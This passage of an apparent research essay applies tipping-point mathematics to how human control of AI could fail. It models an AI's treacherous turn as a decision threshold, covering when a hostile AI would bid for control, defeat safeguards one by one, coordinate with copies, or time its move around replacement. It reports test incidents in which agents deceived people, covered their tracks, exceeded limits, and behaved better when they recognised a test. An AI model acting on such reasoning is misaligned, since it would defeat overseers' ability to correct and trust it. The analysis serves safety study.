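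A treacherous turn can happen without such a plan. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do that only by being helpful, so it helps. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, it has no hidden intention for anyone to find.

### An equilibrium that vanishes at full strength

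The mathematics closest to this view is that of a non-smooth transition. In the smooth fold, dx/dt = m − x², the recovery rate falls gradually to zero. Replacing the square with an absolute value gives

dx/dt = m − |x|

The graph of |x| is a V with a kink at x = 0. For positive m there is again a stable equilibrium, now at x = m, and a tipping threshold at x = −m. They meet and vanish at m = 0. But to the right of the kink, |x| is x, so a small disturbance y from the equilibrium obeys dy/dt = −y and decays as exp(−t). The recovery rate stays at 1 until the equilibrium disappears.

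| Condition m | Recovery rate, smooth fold | Recovery rate, with kink | Distance to threshold, with kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 |

In the bottom row, a push of 0.03 would tip the system, but a tiny test push still dies away as quickly as in the top row.

Noise eventually produces a warning sign, but it comes late. When a fluctuation carries the system past the kink, the pull back towards equilibrium weakens with distance, so the system takes longer to return. With noise of strength D = 0.01, the typical fluctuation is 0.1. At m = 0.3, the kink is three typical fluctuations away, and the variance is less than 1% above its usual value. At m = 0.2, the variance is about 10% above its usual value, and an observer would need a record of around 800 time units to be confident of the rise. But Kramers' formula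 gives an expected wait of only about 340 time units before noise tips the system at m = 0.2, down from about 50,000 at m = 0.3.

Real switches are never perfectly sharp, and rounding off the kink restores some slowing down. If √(x² + 0.01²) − 0.01 replaces |x|, the recovery rate is 0.87 at m = 0.01 and 0.42 at m = 0.001. Someone watching m fall from 1 would therefore see almost no slowing until m reached about 0.01.

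### Tipping in a kinked ocean

Simpson (2025), in *Nonsmooth folds as tipping points*, studied what happens after a non-smooth fold in systems with any number of variables. Once the two equilibria have vanished, the system cannot stay nearby. With one variable, x changes at the rate m − |x|, so if m is negative, x always falls at a speed of at least |m|. With more variables, Simpson found a direction in which every path keeps moving at some minimum speed.

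The proof covers simplified equations that hold close to the kink. Simpson expects the full equations to behave the same way and confirmed this for one example, but left the general case as a conjecture. The result is also only local, so the system may still settle in a distant state or start a large oscillation.

Simpson's illustration is a version of Henry Stommel's model of ocean circulation, which tracks the differences in temperature (T) and salinity (S) between two bodies of water. The rate of water exchange between them depends on |T − S|, and the absolute value creates the kink. When the salinity condition drifts down past 1, the circulation jumps to a different state. Simpson's equations imply a recovery rate of 0.66 when the condition is at 1.2 and 0.60 at the fold, so recovery would slow very little before the circulation tipped.

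It would also tip sooner after passing the fold. Chris Budd and Rachel Kuske compared smooth and non-smooth folds in *Dynamic tipping and cyclic folds, in a one-dimensional non-smooth dynamical system*. Near a smooth fold, a system lingers where its equilibrium used to be, because the forces there are weak over a wide range. If the condition drifts at a slow rate ε, it overshoots the smooth fold by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) before the system tips. At a non-smooth fold, the overshoot is of order ε·log(1/ε), which is smaller for slow drift. With ε = 0.01, their formulas give overshoots of about 0.11 and 0.04, which last about 11 and 4 units of time. People who noticed they had passed a non-smooth fold would therefore have less than half as long to reverse the change.

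A regular disturbance such as the seasons can tip the kinked system before its condition reaches the fold. Rounding the kink delays tipping. If the rounding is large compared with the drift rate, the system behaves much as it would near a smooth fold.

### Chaos is a different problem

In 2010, the ecologists Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham wrote about "non-smooth potentials", a potential being the landscape in which the ball rolls. They were concerned with systems that can't be pictured as a ball resting in a smooth valley, including chaotic systems, which never come to rest. Their phrase is easy to confuse with a kink in an equation.

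Boettiger and colleagues simulated a food chain of three species that migrate between six patches of habitat. When random variation in the environment is low, all three species survive and their numbers fluctuate chaotically. A small increase in that variation drives the top predator to extinction, and the system switches to a regular cycle. As the switch approaches, the variance and skew (lopsidedness) of each species' fluctuations stay the same, even though the environment has become more variable.

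Mathematicians call a sudden change of this kind a crisis. A chaotic system wanders within a limited region, and a small change in conditions can make that region touch the edge of the basin of attraction. The system then eventually wanders out. The usual indicators can also contradict each other before a crisis. In the model of chaotic prey, variance falls while lag-1 autocorrelation rises as heavier predation brings extinction closer.

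In UC Davis' *Climate systems can 'tip' without warning, ecologist says*, Hastings concludes that shifts "with potentially large consequences can happen without warning". The university's summary suggests, plausibly, that this may apply to systems driven by people, such as financial markets. But chaos describes the treacherous turn poorly, because a chaotic system is erratic long before it tips, while Bostrom's AI is steadily helpful until it changes course.

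### A smooth chance and a sudden decision

In a treacherous turn, the kink would come from a choice. Suppose successful control is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and continued compliance is worth c. If an attempt has a probability p of succeeding, it is worth p on average. The AI therefore acts when

p > c

With c = 0.8, the AI complies when its chance of success is 0.79 and makes its bid at 0.81. Its behavior changes abruptly, even though the chance may have risen smoothly for years as the AI became more capable and people gave it access to more systems.

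There is a direct link to the kinked equation. The best the AI can expect is the larger of p and c, which equals

½(p + c + |p − c|)

This contains an absolute value too, and its kink is at p = c, where the AI's decision changes.

The value of compliance, c, includes the prospect of a better attempt later. Suppose an AI sees little other value in complying and expects a 95% chance of success if it waits until next year. If it has a 90% chance of still being in operation then, waiting is worth about 0.86, and it would turn down a 0.8 chance of success today. If it has only a 50% chance of still being in operation, because its developer often replaces models, waiting is worth about 0.48, and it would take the 0.8 chance. Frequent replacement could therefore lead a hostile AI to act earlier, which is good if the attempt fails.

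An AI that prefers working under human direction to being in control has c greater than 1, and it never makes a bid for control, however high p rises. Alignment research tries to produce systems like that, but while p is low, an AI with c = 0.8 behaves identically to one with c = 1.5.

The model assumes that the AI compares its options coherently and can estimate its chances fairly well. Current systems may not do either reliably. If an AI's decisions contained a lot of randomness, its behaviour would change gradually as p approached c, like the rounded kink, and some early misbehaviour would be visible.

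### Why this is harsher than a non-smooth fold

The non-smooth fold explains how a system can tip without slowing down, but its equilibrium, x = m, still falls steadily as the condition worsens. Anyone who knew where the kink was could therefore track the average state and see the tipping point approaching. In a treacherous turn, the average state need not fall beforehand, and in Bostrom's story it improves.

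The AI's decision to take control changes the law of motion. While the AI complies, people correct its mistakes and it may help them do so, which keeps recovery fast. Once it has decided to take control, it works against every correction. In the equation, m would jump from well above zero to below zero without passing through the values in between. This is still a non-smooth transition, but the record of m before the jump contains no trend towards zero.

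The push also has a direction, so Kramers' waiting time does not apply. In the smooth fold with m = 1 and noise of strength 0.1, random kicks take an average of 1.9 million time units to carry the system over the threshold. A steady push of strength 2 towards the threshold takes 1.6. (A steady push weaker than 1 never gets there, because the system's maximum pull is 1.)

Safeguards that are very reliable against accidents may be much less reliable against an opponent. Suppose an AI faces the five safeguards that chance alone would defeat about once in 100,000 days. It attacks them one at a time, and each day it has a one in ten chance of disabling the one it is working on. If nobody notices and repairs the damage, it gets through all five in about 50 days on average. The AI would also look for the route with the fewest or weakest safeguards. Accident records are therefore a poor guide to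 how long a system would hold out against a deliberate bid. That depends much more on how quickly people find and repair what the AI has disabled.

### Would some AI act too early?

The main reply to this view is that AI systems differ and make mistakes, so some would try before they were likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 agents have thresholds that follow a bell curve, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. As the chance of success rises, the number willing to act grows as follows:

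| Chance of success | Agents that act |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 159 |
| 0.8 | 500 |

Long before the typical agent acted, other agents would make a growing number of attempts, which people could treat as a warning. This would not be critical slowing down, because people might recover from the twentieth failed attempt as quickly as from the first.

But with a 0.6 chance of success each, about 14 of the 23 attempts would succeed. The least patient of 1,000 such agents would typically have a threshold of about 0.48, so even the first attempt would have nearly a 50% chance of ending human control.

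The reply works better if thresholds vary more or agents badly overestimate their chances. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first attempt typically comes when the chance of success is only about 0.15, and it fails 85% of the time. Early attempts might also aim for less than full control, such as evading a monitor or copying the model to another computer, and people could survive several of those. But early attempts are useful as a warning because the AI has poor judgement, and a more capable AI would probably have better judgement.

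Another problem is that developers run many copies of the same model. If 1,000 copies share a threshold of 0.8, they all go from not acting at 0.79 to acting at 0.81. Different instructions and information would make their thresholds vary somewhat. But if the thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.01, the first attempt would typically come at about 0.77, and half of the remaining copies would act after a further rise of only 0.03.

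Agents that can communicate might also agree to wait. The impatient ones would then hold back, and a joint attempt could be more likely to succeed than an attempt by any one agent. An AI that thought its copies would reach the same decision might coordinate with them in this way without communicating.

Developers' responses to early attempts can remove later warnings. If developers withdrew every agent with a threshold below 0.7, the next attempt would come when the chance of success was above 0.7, so it would probably succeed. Retraining has the same problem if it teaches a model to wait without changing its aims. Bostrom also suggests that an AI that expects its successor to share its goals may not resist being shut down, and might deliberately malfunction in a way that gives the engineers false confidence in their next design.

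### What tests of current models have found

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set several models a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That was about a fifth of the model's 43 runs, a total given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

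In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

An AI that deceives people and covers its tracks has some of the skills needed for a treacherous turn. But the institute concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task, as were the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake does not fully explain its behaviour, because the agent also broke the limits in runs where it had what it needed.

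The institute's researchers looked further into the motive by replaying the incident in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 kept attacking, and did so in 3 of 25 runs even when its notes included an explicit instruction not to. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models they tested showed the same gap between answers and actions, so asking a model what it thinks of an attack is a poor way to predict what it will do.

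The researchers call this motivated reasoning because Mythos 5 gave many bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and no clearly invalid arguments against it. They think the motive was probably to complete the task, but stress that motives are hard to establish and that much of their evidence comes from the models' own written reasoning.

Another of their results is directly relevant to the decision model. In 100 simulated scenarios, each run several times, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. When it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.8, which attacked in 8% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never did. Some of their restraint therefore seems to have come from a low chance of success rather than an objection to the attack. Anyone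 counting only attacks would have judged GPT-5.5 entirely safe. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like these might attack more often where attacking is easier.

The agents also showed a small sign of coordination. During the original incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. UK AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. These agents shared a task and had no shared plan to take control, but they did not need their operators to set up a way for them to cooperate.

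### Good behaviour under observation

Newer Anthropic models did much better in the simulated scenarios. Claude Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 had considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better aims and how much from recognising the test.

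This problem is growing. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

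Recognising a test does not by itself show that a model would behave worse elsewhere, but a small experiment suggests that it can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding one sentence that told the model the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used only one added sentence, and its author calls the results very tentative.

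Developers could measure this effect more thoroughly. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper's objection is that Anthropic published little about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

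An AI waiting for a chance to take control would need to tell tests from real opportunities, so these findings remove one reason to think a treacherous turn is impossible. They are not evidence that any current model wants control, since a model may be more careful in a test simply because the situation looks suspicious. Mythos 5 showed little patience when it attacked strangers in public to finish an exercise, and it gained no lasting power by doing so. But good results from a model that recognises tests are weak evidence of good aims, because a patient and hostile model would produce them too.

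In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were unsure whether its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

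This was a fairly light review of a single internal document. Anthropic could veto its publication, although METR says the company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. In the decision model's terms, the reviewers are fairly confident that p is low and much less sure about c. The safety from a low p is temporary because capability is rising, and if c is below 1, that safety could run out without the models' behaviour getting worse.

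## What evidence would tell the mechanisms apart

AI systems that mostly behave well, with an occasional serious incident, are consistent with all four views. Any one incident could be a sign of weakening oversight, a safeguard that came too late, bad luck, or an early attempt by an impatient AI. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that would be expected under some views but not others. The views differ most on whether human control of AI restores itself after a disturbance and whether AI changes slowly compared with the institutions that oversee it.

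### Does human control restore itself?

Recovery can slow down only if there is a stable state to recover to. Human control of AI might instead be a long transient, a slow passage between states that looks like an equilibrium while it lasts. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) cites fragmented forests in England that had not reached their new equilibrium after 1,000 years. People have supervised capable AI systems for only a few years, so the fact that control has lasted so far is weak evidence that it is stable.

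The fold equation, dx/dt = m − x², shows how alike the two cases can look. Suppose two systems start at x = 1, one with m fixed at 0.01, just short of the fold, and the other with m fixed at −0.01, just past it, where there is no equilibrium.

| Time | State, just short of the fold | State, just past the fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 30 | 0.10 | −2.4 |

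For roughly the first 15 time units, small pushes die away in both systems, taking longer as x falls. An observer who measured only recovery times might think the second system was still approaching its tipping point. The level distinguishes the two systems, because the first settles at 0.1 while the second keeps falling even though its conditions have stopped changing.

For AI, the matching test is whether oversight returns to its former level after a failure, judged by a fixed standard. If an agency checked one AI decision in ten before a failure and checks one in a hundred a year later, its oversight has not recovered, even if its staff now regard the new routine as normal. Van der Bolt and colleagues warn about what ecologists call shifting baseline syndrome, in which people get used to slowly worsening conditions and stop seeing them as a change.

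The recoveries on record are small. METR rebuilt its set of test tasks in about six months after AI models outgrew it, and people contained the attack on Hugging Face. These cases suggest that control recovers at the scale of one organisation or one incident, but they don't show whether a whole society's control does.

Control can also look steady while the effort needed to maintain it grows. van Beers and colleagues give the example of Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed in 2021. According to the accident report, faults had built up in the aircraft, and its control systems overcompensated and reacted late. A controller that compensates for damage keeps performance normal until it no longer can. If overseers of AI need more staff hours each year to keep the error rate the same, control is probably weakening.

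### Is AI changing slowly enough?

Even if control is a stable state, critical slowing down is measurable only if conditions change slowly. Thompson and Sieber's requirement, which Ashwin and colleagues quote, is

drift rate ≪ slowest recovery rate ≪ all other recovery rates

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". Ashwin and colleagues add that the drift rate is hard to define in general. For AI, one would have to decide how much capability must grow before it counts as a different condition for the overseers.

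If institutions have a recovery time of two years and conditions change materially in one, the drift rate is 1 per year and the recovery rate is 0.5 per year. Drift is then faster than recovery, when it needs to be slower. After a year, 61% of a disturbance remains, and the institution is recovering under different conditions.

Collecting enough recoveries would also take far too long. The relative error in a recovery rate estimated from natural fluctuations is about √(2/N), where N is the record length divided by the recovery time. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate has halved requires two records of about 48 recovery times each, one from before the change and one from after.

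| Recovery time | Length of each record |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 11 months |
| 1 month | 4 years |
| 2 years | 96 years |

Medical researchers can judge a person's balance from a 30-second recording because the body corrects its posture about three times a second, or about 90 times in the recording. An institution with a two-year recovery time would take 180 years to make that many corrections.

In simulations by van der Bolt and colleagues, the usual warning indicators were less reliable when the system responded slowly or conditions changed quickly. In their main model, people harvest a resource more and more heavily until it collapses. When the resource responded at full speed, more than 90% of runs showed a significant rise in the indicators before the collapse. At a fifth of that speed, only about 40% did, although every run supplied 2,500 measurements. All runs showed the rise when the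 harvest increased at the slowest rate, but only 60% to 68% did when it increased eight times as fast. Part of that drop came from having fewer measurements before the collapse, but detection still got worse when the number of measurements was equal.

In a case from human society, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* that the indicators did not reliably anticipate the second wave in European countries. Health authorities had daily infection counts, far better data than anyone has on the oversight of AI.

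An analyst could try to make up for short records by observing many institutions at once. If their disturbances were independent, a hundred similar agencies observed for one year would supply 100 agency-years of data, about as much as one of the records in the bottom row. But the disturbances are not all independent, because a new AI model reaches every agency in the same week.

Another option is to study processes that recover quickly, such as a security team that restores its monitoring within days. These easily meet the requirement, but they may be the wrong processes to watch. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two modes of recovery. The mode that will eventually fail starts out as the faster of the two, so the system's slowest recovery rate stays almost constant until shortly before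 tipping. A company could likewise always restore its monitoring within a day while its ability to retrain staff or change a contract declined.

If AI fails the time-scale test, a lack of measured slowing is almost no evidence about whether control is eroding. Failing the test does not prove that capability will outrun adaptation, because that also requires a lag beyond which people cannot catch up.

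### Mechanisms that act together

Real cases mix these mechanisms. According to *Bridging Prediction and Attribution* (2025), separating outside forcing from a system's internal variability is still challenging.

Noise can tip a system that changes more slowly than its critical rate. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, simulated the moving fold with m = 1 and noise of strength 0.2. When conditions stand still, noise of that strength takes about 2,500 time units on average to tip the system. When conditions moved at the critical speed, about 70% of runs tipped during a single shift. The probability rose gradually with both speed and noise, so there was no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe speeds. If an accident ended human control during a rush of new AI models, the accident and the pace of the releases might both have been necessary, in which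 case it would make little sense to ask which was the real cause.

Fast change can also delay tipping. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated the air in a metre-long duct with an electric mesh. When they raised the power slowly, the air broke into loud oscillations at about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage by 120 millivolts a second, the oscillations began at a power about 470 watts higher. The threshold in this experiment is a Hopf bifurcation, at which a steady state gives way to oscillation, but systems also overshoot folds. People could therefore pass the highest level of AI dependence at which control is sustainable and notice nothing for a while. In the experiment, faster change also shortened the warning time, despite the later onset of oscillations.

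A single system can have both a critical level and a critical rate. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, by Paul O'Keeffe and Sebastian Wieczorek, describes such a case in a model of plants and herbivores. The herbivores graze well on short plants and badly on overgrown ones. If plant growth speeds up gradually, the herbivores multiply in time to keep the plants short. If it speeds up quickly, the plants become overgrown and the herbivores die out despite plentiful food. In some conditions, a slow increase also destroys the balance between plants and herbivores once growth passes a certain level.

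They then made growth rise beyond that level and fall back. For some sizes of increase, the outcome changed three times as they raised the speed. A very slow rise and fall tipped the system because growth stayed beyond the critical level too long. A faster one was safe, a still faster one tipped the system because the herbivores couldn't keep up, and a very brief one was safe because it ended before the system could respond. Comparing only two speeds could therefore suggest that faster change is dangerous or that it is harmless, depending on which speeds were compared.

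### Erosion followed by a bid

Two of the views could both be right, one after the other. Oversight might erode slowly until it collapses, and the collapse might give an AI the opportunity it has been waiting for. This would resemble an accelerating cascade, in which a slow system tips and sets off a faster one. Greenland's melting ice is a possible natural example, since the fresh water could tip the Atlantic's circulation.

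In simulations by Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, one system pushes on a second that responds 20 times as fast. If the first system pushes throughout its own decline, the indicators for the second still have some predictive skill. If it pushes only during its own collapse, the second system starts and finishes tipping while the first is still falling. The indicators for the second then do no better than random guessing, even though it tips at an ordinary fold.

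How an AI's chance of success grows as oversight weakens determines which of these an eroding society would resemble. Suppose an AI's attempt to take control succeeds only if five independent safeguards all fail.

| Chance that each safeguard fails | Chance that the bid succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.96 | 0.82 |

An AI that acts only when its chance of success exceeds 0.8 would have no reason to act until nearly every safeguard had become useless. Layered safeguards are valuable because they keep that chance low for a long time, but they also concentrate the danger in the final stage of their erosion. Tests of the AI's behaviour would show nothing unusual for most of that erosion.

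This is a reason to monitor the institutions as well as the AI, because the institutions change more slowly and their decline might be visible in time. That monitoring has limits too. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues list four requirements for a skilful forecast: conditions that change slowly, weak noise, a reliable estimate of stability, and a trend that continues for as long as the forecast assumes. Even in their simplest example, skill dropped quickly as they forecast further ahead.

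### What a pause would do

The four views also differ on what would happen if AI progress stopped for a time, so considering a pause is a useful way to compare them, whether or not one is likely.

If control is eroding towards a fold but has not reached it, a pause holds the system where it is, provided it stops the condition driving the erosion from changing. In Battu's model of human skill, that condition is how much people use AI. Use could keep rising for years after developers stopped training new models, so a pause on training alone would not stop this kind of erosion.

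Once a system has passed the fold, holding conditions constant does not stop it from tipping. On their fastest runs, Pavithran and Sujith reached maximum power before the oscillations had started. They then kept the power constant, and the oscillations began anyway. Only a timely reversal of conditions can save the system. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek quote a rule for the smooth fold that the system survives if conditions spend a time of less than about 2/√e beyond the fold, where e is the furthest they go past it. With e = 0.01 that is 20 time units, and with e = 0.04 it is 10. Slow systems leave more time for such a reversal, which van der Bolt and colleagues call "catching it in free fall". But people may not agree to act while the evidence is weak and the harm is not yet obvious.

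If the problem is a lag, a pause lets people catch up. An institution with a 12-month delay that trails by 3.3 doublings of AI capability would trail by 1.2 after a complete one-year pause. A pause can also rescue a system that would otherwise have tipped. In the moving fold with m = 1, conditions moving at a speed of 1.1 exceed the critical rate and carry the system from rest to the threshold in 8 time units. If the conditions stop moving before then, the system returns to its equilibrium.

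A pause would not reduce a random hazard unless people used the time to do so, but it would keep more capable AI from raising the hazard.

If an AI is waiting to make a bid for control, a pause freezes its chance of success only if its position does not improve in the meantime. Existing systems could still gain access to more computers, learn how their monitors work, or become harder to switch off. Overseers could also use the time to reduce the AI's chances, but an AI that expected this might act sooner. Suppose it has a 60% chance of success today and a 90% chance of still being in operation after the pause. If it expects its chance of success to rise to 80% by then, waiting gives it a 72% chance overall, so it waits. If it expects better safeguards to cut that chance to 50%, waiting gives it only 45%, so it acts at once. Overseers would therefore want to strengthen security before announcing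 what they plan to do with a pause.

A long pause would also help tell the mechanisms apart. If oversight stopped getting worse, that would suggest erosion short of a fold. If it kept getting worse with both capability and adoption fixed, we might already have passed the fold. A shrinking backlog of untested systems and missing safeguards would point to a lag. An unchanged accident rate would be consistent with chance, and a patient AI might show no change at all. The six-week delay at Anthropic is too short and too narrow for this test, because an institution with a two-year recovery time completes only about 6% of its recovery in six weeks, and other companies' models kept improving.

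Warnings are hard to judge by their results. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues simulated conditions that approached a fold and then turned back. The method correctly detected the loss of stability but predicted a tipping event that did not happen. A warning that persuaded people to pause in time would also look like a false alarm.

### What each view predicts

| View | Recovery times | Near misses | Effect of faster AI progress | Reversibility |
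|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion towards a fold | Lengthen over the years | Similar faults do more damage each year | Control fails sooner, but at about the same level of dependence | Conditions must go back well past the point of collapse |
| Capability outruns adaptation | Normal if AI stands still, longer while it advances quickly | Cluster after new capabilities appear | Decides whether control fails at all | Slowing down works before the threshold, but may not work after it |
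| Chance event or shock | Unchanged | Occur at random times, with many small ones for each large one | Little, unless new systems make accidents more likely | The old stable state still exists, so a large enough push could restore it |
| Bid for control | Unchanged while the AI cooperates | Few, or aimed at the safeguards themselves | Matters if the AI gains on its overseers | The AI resists correction, so the time to act may be short |

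Near misses are the easiest to check now. Developers and government testers have published accounts of several incidents, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* analyses cases in which people lost control of a system with an AI component. Researchers could compare the dates of these incidents with the release dates of new models. Suppose the weeks just after major releases make up a third of the year. If incidents happened at random, seven or more out of ten would fall in those weeks only about 2% of the time. Such a result would count against pure chance, but it would not establish a lag, because people use new models heavily and examine them closely in their first weeks and so would find more incidents then anyway.

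The spacing of AI incidents is a weaker test because serious ones have been few. Exponentially distributed intervals would point to chance, as Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued for the ice-age warmings.

The records of hospitals, banks and public agencies probably contain some data on the effect of adoption speed. Some of these organisations adopted AI tools within months, while others took years to reach the same level of use. If the fast adopters now catch fewer of the AI's errors than slow adopters with the same tools, speed seems to matter in itself. If the two groups perform alike, the level of use is probably what matters. The comparison would need to include several speeds, given the herbivore model's results, and allow for the possibility that careless organisations adopt faster.

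Developers could test part of the last row with the simulated attacks that UK AISI used to study Mythos 5, keeping the target and the harm the same and varying only how easy the attack is. A model that objects to the attack should refuse at every level of difficulty, while one that is weighing its chances should start to attack once success becomes likely, as the decision-threshold model predicts. But a model that recognises the test may refuse throughout for that reason alone.

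Recovery times are the hardest entry to fill in, although they matter most for critical slowing down. Companies log when a service fails and when it restarts, but seldom how long people take to resume proper checks. The only direct evidence on reversibility comes from small experiments, such as the two on groups of AI agents, which gave different results. Running such an experiment on a whole society would risk causing the outcome it is meant to study.

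## What can give warning when critical slowing down is absent

Generic early-warning signals are popular because they need only data. A system that tips without critical slowing down may still give warning, but interpreting the warning takes more knowledge, such as the shape of the well, how conditions will change, or what earlier transitions looked like. Climate scientists can get some of this knowledge from simulations, but most of it does not exist for human control of AI.

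### When recovery speeds up

Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems that become more dangerous while the usual indicators improve. If a well gets narrower but keeps its depth, its sides become steeper and the threshold gets closer. The steeper sides make the ball roll back faster after a push, so variance and autocorrelation fall.

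They prove that narrowing a well by a factor k, with the same noise, affects the chance of escape in the same way as speeding up time by a factor of k². In the fold equation with m = 1 and noise of strength 0.2, halving the width gives:

| | Original well | Half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 2 | 8 |
| Variance | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Autocorrelation at Δt = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Distance to threshold | 2 | 1 |
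| Expected wait before tipping | 2,500 | 620 |

Someone looking for critical slowing down would conclude that the narrow well was much safer, but the system in it tips in a quarter of the time. Narrowing the well has a fairly modest effect, since halving its depth instead would make the system tip in about one-fourteenth of the time.

Titus and colleagues simulated 5,000 populations of an animal that needs others of its kind to thrive, while a rival species took over its territory. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half. Every population had collapsed by the time a tenth of the territory was left. In their population equation, the potential well around the stable population gets shallower as well as narrower as territory shrinks, so narrowing explains only part of the risk.

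Falling variance also occurs when a well gets deeper and the system becomes safer, so it is not an alarm by itself. If a well narrows and flattens at the same time, the two effects can cancel and leave the indicators unchanged. Titus and colleagues conclude that neither signal is reliable without a faithful model of the system.

They also suggest how this could happen in a complex system such as a power grid. When its parts become correlated, each may fail less often, but fewer failures are enough to cause a disaster. AI oversight could change in the same way. If a company replaces five human reviewers with five copies of a very accurate AI monitor, routine errors become rarer and staff fix them sooner, but one blind spot can now defeat all five checks. A company that sees fewer and shorter incidents should also ask how many independent failures it would take to cause a disaster.

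### The distance to a moving boundary

When conditions change quickly, a system can be inside its basin of attraction today and still be certain to tip as conditions keep changing. The relevant boundary separates states that will recover from states that won't, given how conditions will change. An analyst can find this boundary by starting from the edge of the basin at the moment conditions stop changing and running the equations backwards in time.

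In the moving fold with m = 1 and a speed of 1.1, just above the critical rate, the calculation gives:

| Time until conditions stop moving | Largest lag from which the system recovers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.00 |

If conditions will keep moving for 4 more time units, a system that trails its equilibrium by 1.1 will tip even though it is still well inside the basin. If they will move for 10 units, even a system with no lag will tip. An observer who knew that schedule could give warning at the start, 8 units (16 recovery times) before the system reached the edge of the basin. That is far earlier than the delayed indicators in Ritchie and Sieber's simulations.

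In *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026) tested the idea on a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. They added fresh water at a rate that rose for 100 years, stayed at its peak for 300 and fell back over 200. Without noise, the circulation survives this schedule but collapses if the peak lasts 400 years, even though the flow of fresh water never reaches a level at which the healthy state disappears.

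With noise added, some runs on the 300-year schedule collapsed and others survived. The researchers took 100 of each and measured their distance from the moving boundary. At year 100, the distance was no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. It became informative over the next two centuries and was almost perfect by year 400, when the fresh water started to decrease. The recovery rate was useless throughout. With the warning threshold set to catch 95% of the collapses, it usually gave false alarms for at least 80% of the surviving runs.

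The saltiness of the northern Atlantic worked nearly as well as the distance, but only with an alarm level that changed over time, and the researchers had to compare many runs to find that level. The distance didn't need this tuning, because a fixed alarm level of zero worked almost as well as the best changing one.

A warning at year 400 could still help, because people could remove the fresh water faster. The method needs no record of the past, which is an advantage for something as new as AI, but it does need the system's equations, its present state and the future course of its conditions. Nobody has the equations for human control of AI, and the future course includes decisions that developers have not made yet. At best, a forecast would be conditional, for example that institutions will not catch up if AI capability keeps doubling every 3.6 months for another three years. Such a forecast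 would still tell people how long they had to slow down.

### Signals learned from data

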